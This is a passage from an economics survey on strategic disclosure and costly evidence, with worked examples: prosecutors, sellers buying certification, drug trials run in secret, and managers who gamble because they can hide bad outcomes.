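At $k = 9$, the test misses ten guilty defendants, whom the judge acquits along with fifty innocent ones. The prosecutor saves money by making the results that lead to acquittal less conclusive. A result that leads to conviction must still bring the probability of guilt to 0.5, because the judge acquits at anything lower.

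The judge is no worse off when tests become more expensive and the prosecutor buys less evidence, because he never left her any benefit from it. At $k = 9$, she correctly convicts twenty defendants and correctly acquits fifty, so she is right 70 percent of the time, as in every row of the table.

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's version of the example, the cost of a test is proportional to the expected fall in entropy. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as a belief moves away from certainty, so even a small cost rules out conclusive proof of innocence. At one level of cost, the prosecutor chooses a test that produces posteriors of 0.15 and 0.5, and he wins 43 percent of cases. At five times that cost, he runs no test.

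More generally, a higher $k$ never raises the sender's average payoff, even before subtracting the cost of the experiment. A receiver whose interests match the sender's is also worse off. But Gentzkow and Kamenica construct a case in which a receiver gains from higher costs. She makes decisions about two separate facts, and when experiments are free, the sender fully reveals the one that matters less to her. When experiments cost a little, he gives her some information about the one that matters more. So a higher cost can change what he investigates, but it can't lead him to run an experiment that is more informative in every respect.

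As with free tests, the prosecutor would make the same choices in secret if an expert would certify a probability of guilt of 0.5 or more. Secrecy matters more when the receiver's response to silence depends on what she thinks the sender did.

### Paying to prove a result

Whitmeyer and Zhang study a seller in that position. He can investigate his product's quality however he likes to form an estimate of it. He can then pay a certifier to prove exactly what his estimate is, or say nothing. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

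Start with a free investigation that buyers can't see. Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the certification fee is $f$, and buyers pay $N$ when the seller says nothing. Certifying an estimate of $x$ earns him $x - f$, so he does it only if $x$ is at least $N + f$. He has no wish to blur qualities above this cutoff with those below it, since doing so would waste the chance to hide the low ones. Silent sellers therefore have qualities between 0 and the cutoff $x^*$, and their average quality is half the cutoff. In equilibrium,

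$$x^* = N + f \quad\text{and}\quad N = \frac{x^*}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad x^* = 2f.$$

With a fee of 0.1, the seller buys a certificate if the quality is above 0.2, and buyers pay 0.1 for a good without one. A seller whose good has quality 0.15 stays silent because a certificate would raise the price by only 0.05, which is less than the fee. If the fee is 0.5 or more, no seller buys a certificate.

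The seller doesn't care how much detail he learns about qualities above 0.2. He could learn the exact quality and certify it, or learn only that it is above 0.2 and certify an estimate of 0.6. His average price is the same either way, and he pays the fee equally often. The detail does matter to buyers, because prices reflect 99 percent of the variance in quality in the most detailed equilibrium and only 48 percent in the coarsest.

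### Cheap evidence is not free evidence

Now suppose finer evidence costs more. If the seller planned to certify two different estimates, he could replace them with their average. He would get the same average price and pay the same fees, but spend less on the investigation. The same argument applies to two estimates he planned to hide. He therefore distinguishes at most two results, good news that he certifies and bad news that he hides.

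This holds however small the cost of detail is. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that as the cost shrinks to zero, every equilibrium approaches the coarsest of the free-evidence equilibria. In that limit, with a fee of 0.1, prices reflect about 48 percent of the variance in quality. The 99 percent outcome is an equilibrium only if detail is free.

A seller may prefer a coarse test because the seller pays for the detail and only the buyers benefit from it. How much a coarse test saves depends on the kind of test. A surveyor who inspects every room of a house charges more than one who inspects only the foundations. But a laboratory that measures the concentration of a chemical gets an exact number anyway, so the seller saves nothing by asking only whether it exceeds some limit. DeMarzo and colleagues consider testing costs that are the same for every test, which give the seller no reason to prefer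 a coarse one.

### Why visibility hurts the buyers

If buyers can see how the seller investigates, he chooses not to investigate, because doing so could not raise the average price above 0.5. When evidence is costly, this is the only equilibrium.

The seller can thus commit to ignorance when buyers can see whether he investigates. If they couldn't see this but still paid 0.5 for silence, and he could learn the quality for free and certify it for a fee of 0.1, he would certify any quality above 0.6 and otherwise say nothing. This would earn him 0.58 on average. Buyers would anticipate this and pay less for silence, which would lead him to certify lower qualities too, until silence was worth only 0.1. He would then pay the fee 80 percent of the time and earn 0.42 on average, less than the 0.5 he earns when buyers can see that he hasn't investigated.

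So the buyers prefer a hidden choice, and the seller would pay to have his choice made public. The part of the argument about public investigation also applies to a sender whose payoff is concave in the receiver's estimate, since he too does best to reveal nothing. It doesn't apply to the prosecutor, whose payoff jumps at 0.5. He is willing to pay for a public test because with good news he can win convictions he couldn't get otherwise.

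### How a fee can help the buyers

If the seller already knows the quality, buyers are better off when certification is free, because a higher fee only leads him to hide more of what he knows. But if he has to pay for what he learns, free certification leaves buyers with no surplus.

Suppose the seller pays for an investigation and can certify the result for free. Buyers are suspicious of silence, so he would show them any result that brings a higher price than silence would. If he showed them every result, his price would average 0.5, which he could have got without investigating by certifying that his estimate was still 0.5. So the investigation is worth paying for only if it sometimes produces bad news that he would hide.

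The seller can't hide bad news in equilibrium when certification is free. Suppose his bad news were an estimate of $N$, so that buyers correctly paid $N$ for silence. He could investigate a little further. If the estimate rose, he would certify it, and if it fell, he would stay silent and still get $N$. For a small enough investigation, the gain exceeds the extra cost. He would therefore never stop at an estimate of $N$, so the buyers' belief about silence would be wrong. In the only equilibrium, he learns nothing and certifies that he has learned nothing.

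A fee makes it possible to stop there. Small improvements on $N$ are no longer worth certifying, so he has no reason to refine his bad news, and he can hide it among other silent cases. We can compute the effect for a uniform quality if the investigation costs $k$ times the expected squared movement of the seller's estimate. Suppose he learns only whether quality is above a cutoff $t$. His estimate then moves from 0.5 to either $t/2$ or $(1+t)/2$, at a cost of $kt(1-t)/4$. If he certifies only the higher estimate, he earns

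$$tN + (1-t)\left(\frac{1+t}{2} - f\right) - \frac{k\,t(1-t)}{4}.$$

Buyers can't see the cutoff, so he treats $N$ as fixed when he chooses it. Setting the derivative to zero and then requiring buyers to be right about silence, so that $N = t/2$, gives

$$t = \frac{4f - k}{2(1-k)}.$$

As $k$ shrinks, $t$ approaches $2f$, the cutoff when evidence is free. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that, for $k$ below 1, he investigates when the fee is between $k/4$ and $1/2 - k/4$. The table gives the results for $k = 0.2$.

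| Fee | What the seller does | Variance in quality that prices reflect | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certifies that he has learned nothing | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | Certifies that he has learned nothing | 0% | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | Certifies if quality is above 0.125 | 33% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | Certifies if quality is above 0.5 | 75% | 0.36 |
| 0.40 | Certifies if quality is above 0.875 | 33% | 0.44 |
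| 0.45 or more | Learns nothing and stays silent | 0% | 0.50 |

Buyers do best with a fee of 0.25, at which the certificate splits the market in half. That is also the worst fee in the table for the seller. If $k$ is above 1, no fee gets him to investigate, with one exception for each $k$.

Whitmeyer and Zhang leave open what fee a profit-seeking certifier would choose. In this example, a certifier with no costs of its own would earn the most by charging a fee of 0.225, at which prices reflect 74 percent of the variance. Its interests are close to the buyers' here, because it can sell certificates at a good price only when there is something worth certifying.

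The result for free certification depends on the seller being able to prove he has learned nothing. Often he can't, as in Dye's model, where sellers without evidence have to stay silent. Whitmeyer and Zhang argue that their main findings hold there too, with the chance that evidence fails to arrive replacing the fee. In both cases, a seller can hide bad news by staying silent.

### One price for the whole truth

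In an older approach from accounting research, the seller can only buy a given piece of information at a fixed cost or go without. *Acquisition and discretionary disclosure of private information and its implications* (Pae, 1999) takes this approach and adds the assumption that the manager (the seller) knows the cost but investors (the buyers) don't. Investors therefore can't be sure whether a silent manager found bad news or found the investigation too expensive. *Unbalanced Information and the Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities* (Einhorn and Ziv, 2007) later adopted the same assumption about the cost.

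We can see what the uncertainty does by returning to the seller with a uniform quality. Certification is now free, but he can't prove that he hasn't investigated. If buyers pay $N$ for silence, learning the exact quality raises his average price by

$$\frac{1+N^2}{2} - N = \frac{(1-N)^2}{2},$$

because he shows any quality above $N$ and hides the rest.

Suppose first that every seller would have to pay 0.3 to learn the quality, and that buyers know this. If buyers think nobody investigates, they pay 0.5 to a seller who discloses nothing. Investigating would then gain a seller only 0.125 before the cost, so nobody does it. If buyers think everybody investigates, they pay nothing to a seller who discloses nothing. Investigating then gains a seller 0.5 on average before the cost, so everybody pays 0.3 to avoid looking like they have something to hide. Both outcomes are equilibria, and sellers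 earn 0.5 when nobody investigates but only 0.2 on average when everybody does. Both equilibria exist for any cost between 0.125 and 0.5.

Suppose instead that investigating costs 0.05 for half of the sellers and 0.6 for the others, and that buyers can't tell them apart. Only the first half investigate. Buyers pay 0.41 to a seller who discloses nothing, which is the average quality of the sellers who didn't investigate and those who found a quality below 0.41. The sellers with the low cost get an average price of 0.59, and the others get 0.41. As in Dye's model, only some sellers have evidence, but here that is because only some chose to buy it. The overall average price is still 0.5, so sellers as a group gain nothing from the money they spend on investigating.

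*The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency* (Guttman and Meng, 2021) finds overspending on information even when it is useful to the firm itself. A manager can make a hidden effort to learn how productive a project will be, which helps him decide how much to invest. If he also cares about the current share price, he spends more on learning than is efficient, because he can withhold bad news and investors can't tell him apart from a manager who learned nothing.

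A seller may also pay to find out how reliable an existing estimate is. Hughes and Pae (2004) study this choice in *Voluntary disclosure of precision information*, again with a fixed cost. Suppose buyers expect a house to be worth 100 and have seen an appraisal of 120, but don't know how precise it is. They should give the appraisal a weight of 0.8 and pay 116 if it is precise, or give it a weight of 0.4 and pay 108 if it is rough. If both are equally likely and buyers know the seller hasn't checked, they pay 112.

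A seller who can check in secret would want to show proof that the appraisal is precise and hide proof that it is rough. If buyers still paid 112 when he showed no proof, checking would raise his average price to 114, so he would check at any cost below 2. Proof of precision raises the price only when the appraisal is higher than buyers expected. With an appraisal of 80, a precise appraisal would lower the price to 84 and a rough one only to 92, so he would show proof that it was rough and hide proof that it was precise.

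## Paying for each further trial

A company that wants stronger evidence often can't buy a more precise test and has to run the same one again. Each further trial costs money, and the receiver may not see how many the company paid for. Whether the company still gets the commitment payoff depends on when it can decide to stop.

### Research planned in advance

Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, studies a sender who decides how much research to do before seeing any results. The research produces a series of verifiable results, and the sender can choose which ones to report.

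Suppose a dealer is selling ten used machines as a single lot. Each machine is equally likely to work or not. A working machine is worth 1 and a broken one is worth nothing, so buyers pay the expected number of working machines. The dealer can prove that a machine works by testing it. The first test costs 0.06, the second 0.12, and so on, because the remaining machines are harder to reach.

If buyers can see how many machines he tests, he tests none, because testing can't raise the average price above 5.

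Now suppose buyers can't see this and expect him to test eight. If he shows them five working machines, they conclude that the other three he tested were broken. They value the two untested machines at 0.5 each and pay 6. If he had tested only seven, they would still assume that he had tested an eighth and found it broken, so each test he skips lowers his average price by 0.5.

| Machines tested | Average price | Cost of tests | Dealer's payoff |
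|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| 7 | 4.50 | 1.68 | 2.82 |
| 8 | 5.00 | 2.16 | 2.84 |
| 9 | at most 5.50 | 2.70 | at most 2.80 |

The dealer tests eight, as buyers expected, and hiding the failures doesn't raise his average price, which is still 5. But he has spent 2.16 on tests that he would have skipped if he had tested in public. Henry also finds that when the receiver can't observe the research effort, the sender does more research, discloses all of it and ends up strictly worse off.

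But the buyers now learn about eight machines instead of none. A duty to report every test would undo this, as it did for the firm with the square-root payoff. Henry concludes that mandatory disclosure can lower welfare when the extra research is valuable to society. He also identifies situations in which the sender does withhold evidence, and the argument for a disclosure rule is stronger there.

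### Giving up after bad results

The dealer had fixed the number of tests in advance, so buyers could count his missing results. In *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014), the sender instead decides after each trial whether to run another. The receiver can then work out the sender's plan but not how many trials he ran, so the unraveling argument no longer applies.

The model has two equally likely states and two actions. Each trial has a fixed accuracy. The sender can run as many trials as he is willing to pay for, and he can hide the failures. Suppose a company earns 1 if its drug is approved by a regulator, who approves it if she thinks the probability that it is good is at least 0.8. A trial costs 0.1 and gives the right answer seven times in eight, whether the drug is good or bad.

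If the regulator asked for one successful trial, a company with a bad drug would need eight attempts on average to get one. Eight trials would cost 0.8, which is less than approval is worth, so the company would keep trying even if it were certain the drug was bad. Every company would eventually have a success to show, so the regulator would learn nothing from it.

Suppose she asks for two successes. A company certain that its drug is bad would now expect to pay 1.6, so it prefers to give up. After one failure, the probability that the drug is good falls to 1/8, and another trial is still barely worth the money. After two failures, the probability falls to 1/50, and the company quits. But if either of the first two trials succeeds, the company needs only one more success and keeps running trials until it gets one.

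The company therefore gives up only if its first two trials both fail, which happens to 1 in 64 good drugs and 49 in 64 bad ones. A drug with two successes is good with probability 63/78, or about 0.81, and the regulator approves it.

| Successes she demands | Good drugs approved | Bad drugs approved | Chance that an approved drug is good | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | – | 0 |
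| 2 | 98% | 23% | 81% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 87% | 4% | 95% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 86% | 1% | 99% | 0.17 |

The regulator learns nothing about the drug from the second success, because every company with one early success eventually gets another. Requiring it only makes the search expensive enough that pessimistic companies stop. If the company could commit to running at most two trials and reporting only whether either succeeded, the regulator would approve the same drugs, and the company would run 1.5 trials on average instead of 3 and earn 0.46 instead of 0.31. In this example, the cost per trial makes persuasion possible, but the company spends part of its gain on the extra trials it needs to be believed.

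For a general version, let $U$ be the value of approval, $c$ the cost of a trial, $p$ its accuracy and $n$ the number of successes demanded. With a bad drug, $n$ successes take $n/(1-p)$ trials on average. The evidence can persuade only if someone certain of having a bad drug would give up, which requires

$$n > \frac{(1-p)\,U}{c}.$$

The sender must also be willing to start, and he certainly is if $n \le 2p(1-p)U/c$. If the trials are barely better than coin flips, the two bounds almost coincide, because early failures are then weak evidence about later chances. A demanding standard may then deter everyone or no one. Felgenhauer and Schulte also show that nobody can persuade if a trial costs more than half of what approval is worth, because even the first trial is then not worth running. They show the same for free trials, because anyone can then collect any number of successes.

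Between these extremes, a high cost can remove the conflict between secrecy and credibility. If a trial costs 0.25, a single success is enough for the regulator because the company quits after one failure. The company earns 0.25, the same as if the regulator could watch every trial.

The same evidence is less persuasive when it comes from a party with more to gain. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that a small environmental group can therefore be more persuasive than a big firm with identical findings, because the firm would have kept looking for longer. They also suggest that researchers must supply more robustness checks as computing gets cheaper, and note that appendices grew from about 6 percent of the average *Econometrica* paper in 1985 to 21 percent in 2009. That growth fits the theory, but it could have many other causes.

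Raising the standard works only while the receiver can read all the evidence. If she can read at most $N$ results, no standard is persuasive once $c$ falls to $(1-p)U/N$ or below. When $c = 0.1$, a regulator who could read only one result would never approve. Restricting which methods count can then help, because it makes favorable results harder to find. Felgenhauer and Schulte use this to explain why journals may resist new methods, even ones that are better at face value.

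The cost does not play this role if either finding would benefit the sender. When a journal is equally willing to publish evidence for or against a hypothesis, the researcher argues for whichever side first has enough supporting results, which is more likely to be the true side. Cheap trials then make research more attractive without weakening the evidence it produces.

### When the sender designs each trial

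With trials of fixed accuracy, the sender can't choose the commitment experiment itself. Felgenhauer and Loerke let him design every trial, and Arieli and Stewart credit them with finding parameter conditions under which the commitment outcome is feasible with two states and two actions. We can derive such a condition for the prosecutor if every test costs $c$ whatever its design and he shows the judge both the design and the result.

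His commitment test clears only innocent defendants. After it clears one, he can pay $c$ to run it again, with a 3/7 chance of a flag and a conviction worth 1. If $c$ is below 3/7, he keeps running the test until he gets a flag, so a flag means nothing. If $c$ is at least 3/7, he stops after one test. He must also be willing to run the first one, which wins 60 percent of cases. The commitment outcome therefore survives when $c$ lies between 3/7 and 0.6. For a prior $\mu_0$ and a receiver who acts at belief $a$, the condition is

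$$\frac{\mu_0(1-a)}{(1-\mu_0)\,a} \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{\mu_0}{a}.$$

When tests cost less than this, the prosecutor needs a stricter test. If the test flags innocent defendants with probability $c$, a second attempt costs exactly as much as it is worth, so he can stop after the first. The judge can refuse to convict on a laxer test because she may suspect that he is hiding results that cleared the defendant.

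| Cost of a test | Innocent flagged | Convictions | Payoff after cost, hidden tests | Payoff after cost, public test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 51% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 31% | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Cheaper tests raise the prosecutor's payoff in both cases, but they make the commitment payoff harder to reach. As the cost approaches zero, he gets only the full-disclosure payoff of 0.3. The judge benefits. At a cost of 0.1, she decides 93 percent of cases correctly, compared with 70 percent under commitment.

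The lower rows fit the finding that private experiments persuade less often but inform the receiver better. This finding holds in every equilibrium that is not Pareto dominated, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for one party without being worse for the other. Felgenhauer and Loerke also find that the receiver's decisions improve as the sender's stakes rise. In the example, a prosecutor who valued convictions more would be tempted to try again even with a smaller chance of success, so the judge would have to insist on a stricter test.

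The commitment verdicts can still occur when tests cost little, but the prosecutor doesn't profit from them. At a cost of 0.1 per test, he is indifferent about retrying the test that flags one innocent defendant in ten. If he retries 85 percent of the time after each failure, the test eventually flags 3/7 of the innocent defendants. A flagged defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge convicts. The conviction rate returns to 60 percent, but the extra tests cost as much as the extra convictions are worth, so the prosecutor still earns 0.27.

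The seller in Arieli and Stewart's model also repeats a strict test until the receiver's belief is what it would be under commitment. But his tests are free and outside constraints limit their number, so he keeps the whole gain from the extra attempts. A limit on the number of trials can therefore preserve the commitment payoff where a price per trial would use it up. The prosecutor's problem also depends on the lack of a public experiment. In Dai and colleagues' model, where a public experiment comes first, free hidden experiments can't undo the commitment outcome when the receiver has only two actions.

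Secrecy can even help the sender if examining the design takes the receiver effort. Felgenhauer (2017), in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, studies a receiver who sees the result without effort but must work to find out how reliable the experiment was. The prosecutor's public commitment test leaves the judge no better off than acquitting everyone, so she would not make even a small effort to read its error rates. He would then run a test that flags everybody, and she would ignore it, so persuasion fails completely however little effort reading takes.

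When the prosecutor can hide experiments, he can still persuade the judge if the costs of testing and reading are both low enough. A judge who reads the file and finds an unexpectedly lax test can suspect hidden results and acquit, so the prosecutor has reason to choose a test strict enough to make reading worthwhile for her. In the equilibrium that Felgenhauer finds best for the prosecutor, the judge reads only some of the time. After an unfavorable result, the prosecutor sometimes gives up and sometimes runs an uninformative experiment that always comes out in his favor, hoping she won't read the file.

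### When hidden tests help the receiver

The judge gained from hidden tests because they forced the prosecutor to use a stricter test. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, finds that hidden tests can also help a regulator when the company would withdraw a product it knew to be dangerous, perhaps for fear of lawsuits. The regulator and the company then differ only in that the regulator is more cautious. Tests are free until a deadline, which Herresthal interprets as a limiting case of a cost that rises with the amount of testing.

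We can reduce her model to a single study. Of 100 drugs already on sale, 60 are safe and 40 are unsafe. A study would prove 48 of the safe drugs safe and 20 of the unsafe drugs unsafe. It would be inconclusive for the other 32, of which 12 are safe. The regulator keeps a drug on the market if it is safe with probability at least 0.5, so she would withdraw the inconclusive drugs, which are safe with probability only 12/32, or 0.375. The company would keep them on the market.

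| Lowest probability of safety the company accepts | Correct decisions, visible study | Correct decisions, hidden study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 (it runs no study) | 80 |
| 0.3 | 88 | 80 |

A company with a standard of 0.1 minds losing a safe drug nine times as much as keeping an unsafe one. It won't run a study the regulator can see, because the regulator would withdraw 12 safe drugs after inconclusive results. If it can run the study in secret, it does, and reports only proof that a drug is dangerous. The regulator then leaves the other 80 drugs, 60 of them safe, on the market, and both it and the company gain.

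A company with a standard of 0.3 would run the study even if the results were public, so hiding them only deprives the regulator of information. Herresthal therefore predicts that trial registries improve regulation when the two sides' standards are close and harm both sides when the standards are far apart.

Under either standard, hiding gives the company the decision it prefers after every result, so no commitment about this study could earn it more. This holds only if the regulator keeps a drug on the market when the company says nothing. If she required a probability of safety above 0.75, silence would lead to withdrawal, and the company would run the study and disclose its findings whether or not she could watch. Her gain from hidden testing also requires that inconclusive results count against the drug. If they counted in its favor, the company would always test, and she would never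 gain from letting it test in secret.

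## How the prospect of disclosure distorts real decisions

An experiment provides information about the world without changing it, so a drug is as good after a failed trial as it was before. But many senders report on outcomes they helped bring about, such as a manager who announces the results of a project he chose. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) shows that the freedom to hide bad results can lead such a sender to make worse decisions, and that he ends up worse off than if he had no control over what others learn.

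### The safe project and the gamble

Their main example can be set in a listed company. A manager secretly chooses between two projects. The safe one yields 4, and the risky one yields 0 or 6 with equal chance, for an average of 3. With probability $q$, he receives proof of the outcome before it becomes public, and he can show or hide that proof. If he receives none, he can't demonstrate that, as in Dye's model. Investors then price the company at the outcome they expect, and the manager wants the highest possible price.

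Suppose investors believe he chose the safe project. They then pay 4 when he shows nothing. If he secretly switches to the risky project, he can show an outcome of 6 whenever he has proof of it, and otherwise say nothing. His average price is

$$(1-q)\cdot 4 + q\left(\tfrac12\cdot 4+\tfrac12\cdot 6\right) = 4+q.$$

He therefore switches, however small $q$ is, so the safe project can't be his equilibrium choice.

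Now suppose investors expect the risky project. A manager who shows nothing either has no proof, in which case the outcome is 3 on average, or is hiding a 0. The value of silence is therefore

$$N = \frac{(1-q)\cdot 3 + \tfrac q2\cdot 0}{(1-q)+\tfrac q2} = \frac{3(1-q)}{1-q/2}.$$

The manager's choice of project affects the price only if proof arrives. The price is then 4 with the safe project, and either 6 or $N$ with the risky one. He sticks with the risky project if $(6+N)/2$ is at least 4, that is, if $N$ is at least 2, which holds when $q$ is at most 1/2. Investors foresee the gamble and pay 3 on average, so the manager earns 3 instead of 4.

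When $q$ is above 1/2, if investors were sure he had chosen the risky project, silence would be worth less than 2 and he would switch back to the safe one. In equilibrium he therefore randomizes, choosing the risky project with probability $2(1-q)$. This keeps the value of silence at 2, and he earns $2+2q$ on average.

| Chance of proof | Value of silence | Chance that he gambles | Average payoff |
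|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.57 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 75% | 2.00 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 20% | 3.8 |

If proof always arrived, unraveling would force him to reveal every outcome, and he would choose the safe project.

### Secret choice and the freedom to hide

The manager can choose in secret, and he can hide what he finds. Taking away either freedom would restore the safe project.

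Suppose the manager had to show all the proof he received. Investors would then see the outcome with probability $q$, whether it was good or bad. If a project's mean outcome is $E$, his average price would be $qE + (1-q)N$. He can't change $N$, because investors don't see his choice, so he does best with the project that has the highest mean. Switching from the safe project to the risky one would lower his average price from 4 to $4-q$. Ben-Porath and colleagues use this case as their benchmark. The manager chooses the best project whenever the chance of disclosure doesn't depend on the outcome.

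Suppose instead that investors could see which project he chose. Their valuations would then average to the mean of that project whatever outcomes he hid, so he would choose the safe one and earn 4. Being free to hide bad outcomes would not lower his payoff, just as it does not lower the payoff of a sender who chooses an experiment in public.

Secrecy does more harm when the hidden choice is of a project than when it is of a test. The seller in DeMarzo and colleagues' model can't change the average quality of his asset by secretly choosing a test, so he loses only what he spends on testing. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that this is the special case of their model in which every project has the same mean. In their general model, the manager can choose a project with a lower mean, and he does so because it gives him better outcomes to show.

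The example depends on investors accepting proof of an outcome they thought impossible. If they are certain that the manager chose the safe project, and all evidence is slightly noisy, they can dismiss a report of 6 as an error, which makes the safe project an equilibrium choice. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that this exception disappears if every project can produce the same set of outcomes, because investors then have no reason to rule out any outcome.

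### A taste for risk

In the general model, the manager gives weight $\alpha$ to the true outcome $x$ and weight $1-\alpha$ to investors' valuation. A project $F$ is worth

$$\alpha\,E_F[x] + (1-\alpha)\Big[(1-q)N + q\,E_F\max\{x,N\}\Big]$$

to him. The last term is like the payoff from a financial option. When proof arrives, he gets the full benefit of any outcome above $N$, and any outcome below $N$ still earns him $N$. An option is worth more when the underlying price varies more, and he likewise prefers projects with more variable outcomes.

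Ben-Porath and colleagues call one project strongly riskier than another if it has the same mean but, for every target between the worst and best possible outcomes, falls short of the target by more on average. Suppose all projects have the same worst and best outcomes, proof arrives only sometimes, and the manager gives some weight to investors' valuation. He then never chooses a project if a strongly riskier one is available. Since he strictly prefers the riskier project, he would choose it even if its mean were slightly lower.

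Caring about the true outcome restrains him. In the example, he keeps to the safe project if the weight $\alpha$ he gives the true outcome is at least $q/(1+q)$, where $q$ is the probability that proof arrives. If proof arrives half the time, this threshold is one third.

Guttman and Meng find the same preference for risk in a model where the riskier project is worse for a different reason. A manager chooses between two projects that are equally productive on average, may learn how productive his project is, and then decides how much to invest. If productivity is $x$ and he invests $I$, the project earns $2\sqrt{xI}-I$. A manager who knows $x$ invests $I=x$ and earns $x$. One who doesn't know $x$ has to guess how much to invest, and he loses more on average from guessing wrong when productivity is more variable.

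Suppose the safe project's productivity is certain to be 4, and the risky project's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. A manager who has to guess earns 4 from the safe project and 3.56 from the risky one. If he cares equally about the current share price and the eventual cash flow, he chooses the safe project when his chance of learning productivity is below 31 percent, randomizes between the two when it is between 31 and 42 percent, and chooses the risky one when it is above 42 percent.

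Better information can therefore increase the expected loss of cash flow, which grows from zero to about 0.26 as the chance of learning productivity rises from 31 to 42 percent. The loss shrinks as the chance rises further, because a manager who knows the productivity loses nothing by having chosen the risky project. Guttman and Meng prove that their equilibrium is unique and use this to show that a manager who cares more about the current price is more likely to gamble.

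### How much the manager can lose

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that if outcomes are never negative, the manager always earns at least half of what the best project would yield. Suppose he cares only about the price, chooses project $F$ in equilibrium, and could have chosen the best project, $G$. Since he doesn't gain by switching,

$$E_F[x] + N \;\ge\; E_F\max\{x,N\} \;\ge\; E_G\max\{x,N\} \;\ge\; E_G[x].$$

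Silence is never better than average news, so $N$ is at most $E_F[x]$. The left side is therefore at most $2E_F[x]$, which makes $E_F[x]$ at least half of $E_G[x]$. (This version assumes that he doesn't randomize, but the result holds if he does.)

The loss can be close to one half. Suppose one project pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 1. The other pays 1.89 for certain. The manager gets proof of the outcome one time in ten. If investors expect the long shot, they pay 0.90 when he discloses nothing. When he has proof, he reveals a success and hides a failure, so the long shot brings an average price of $0.01\times100+0.99\times0.90$, or about 1.89, as much as the certain project would. He therefore has no reason to switch, and he earns 1 on average rather than 1.89.

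This example is extreme because the manager cares only about the price, and his choice affects the price only in the rare cases when proof arrives. If he gives the true outcome a weight of $\alpha$, he earns at least a fraction $(1+\sqrt\alpha)/2$ of the best project's yield, however often proof arrives. With a weight of a quarter, for example, he earns at least 75 percent of it.

In these fractions, the worst possible outcome counts as a payoff of 0. If a project could lose 10, and the best one yielded 4 on average, the guarantee of one half would mean only that he gets at least −3, the midpoint between −10 and 4. So the guarantee gives little protection to a company that could suffer very large losses.

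Caring more about the true outcome always raises the guaranteed fraction, but it can lower what the manager earns from a given set of projects. Suppose he randomizes between the best project and a worse one that more often gives him something good to show. Caring more about the outcome makes the best project more attractive to him. He stays willing to randomize only if silence becomes less valuable, which requires investors to think he is less likely to have chosen the best project. In equilibrium, he therefore chooses it less often.

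A company could avoid the problem entirely by paying its manager only for the final outcome. Ben-Porath and colleagues give two reasons why it might not. The manager needs some income before that outcome arrives. And shareholders who may have to sell early benefit when he publicizes good news, so once he has chosen a project, they would want to renegotiate his contract to reward a high share price.

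### A rival who also has evidence

Someone else may also have proof of the outcome. For example, a politician running for reelection can publicize his policy's successes, and a challenger can publicize its failures. Ben-Porath and colleagues add a challenger who wants the receiver's belief to be as low as possible.

Suppose first that only the challenger can have proof of the outcome, with probability $q$, and that the incumbent cares only about what voters believe the outcome to be. The incumbent chooses between a safe policy that yields 2 and a risky one that yields 0 or 6 with equal chance. If voters expect the safe policy, they assume an outcome of 2 when they see no proof. If the incumbent switched to the risky policy, a challenger with proof would reveal a 0 but hide a 6, so voters' average belief would fall from 2 to $2-q$. The incumbent can therefore stay with the safe policy even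 though the risky one yields 3 on average.

This bias can be much more damaging than the manager's taste for risk. The incumbent is sure only of a fraction

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)q}$$

of the best policy's yield, which is nothing at all if $\alpha$ is 0. In the example, the safe policy could yield 0.01 instead of 2, and he could still be stuck with it in equilibrium.

When both the incumbent and his challenger can have proof of a policy's outcome, the incumbent takes too much risk if he is more likely to have it and too little if the challenger is. If they are equally likely to have it, he chooses the best policy. He reveals outcomes that are better than voters assume and the challenger reveals the worse ones, so with equal access voters learn of good and bad outcomes equally often, as they would under a duty to disclose. This is true even if the two sides tend to get their proof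 at the same time.

We can check this by adding a challenger to the manager's original example, with projects that yield 4 for certain or 0 or 6. Let the manager have proof with probability $q_1$ and the challenger with probability $q_2$. If investors expect the safe project, switching to the risky one changes the average price from 4 to

$$4 + q_1 - 2q_2.$$

The safe project is therefore an equilibrium choice if the challenger is at least half as likely as the manager to have proof. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that, in general, giving more access to proof to the side that has less improves the worst possible outcome. They suggest that a free press can help keep the two sides' access equal.

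### Projects that give the manager something to show

Ben-Porath and colleagues find that when two risky projects have the same possible outcomes and probabilities, the manager never chooses the one less likely to produce proof of its outcome. This preference does no harm when the projects are otherwise equal, but he may also give up a much better project because he would have no proof of its outcome.

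Suppose a manager who cares only about the price investors set must choose between two projects. A long research program is certain to be worth 100 but produces no proof before the price is set. A small product is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2, and proof of its outcome always arrives in time. If investors expect the product, they take silence to mean that it failed and pay nothing. Switching to the research would therefore earn the manager nothing, so he stays with the product, which earns him 1 on average.

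The manager's guarantee has fallen from one half of the best project's yield to a fraction $\alpha$ of it. But this equilibrium is fragile, because he would switch to the research if he gave the true outcome a weight of more than 1 percent. In another equilibrium, investors expect the research and pay 100 if the manager discloses nothing, and he has no reason to choose anything else.

Wen (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Investment*, studies a company that can disclose an investment's cash flow only if it makes the investment. According to Guttman and Meng, this cash flow is correlated with the company's other business, so disclosing it informs the market about both. Wen finds that a company may make an unprofitable investment to be able to make this disclosure.

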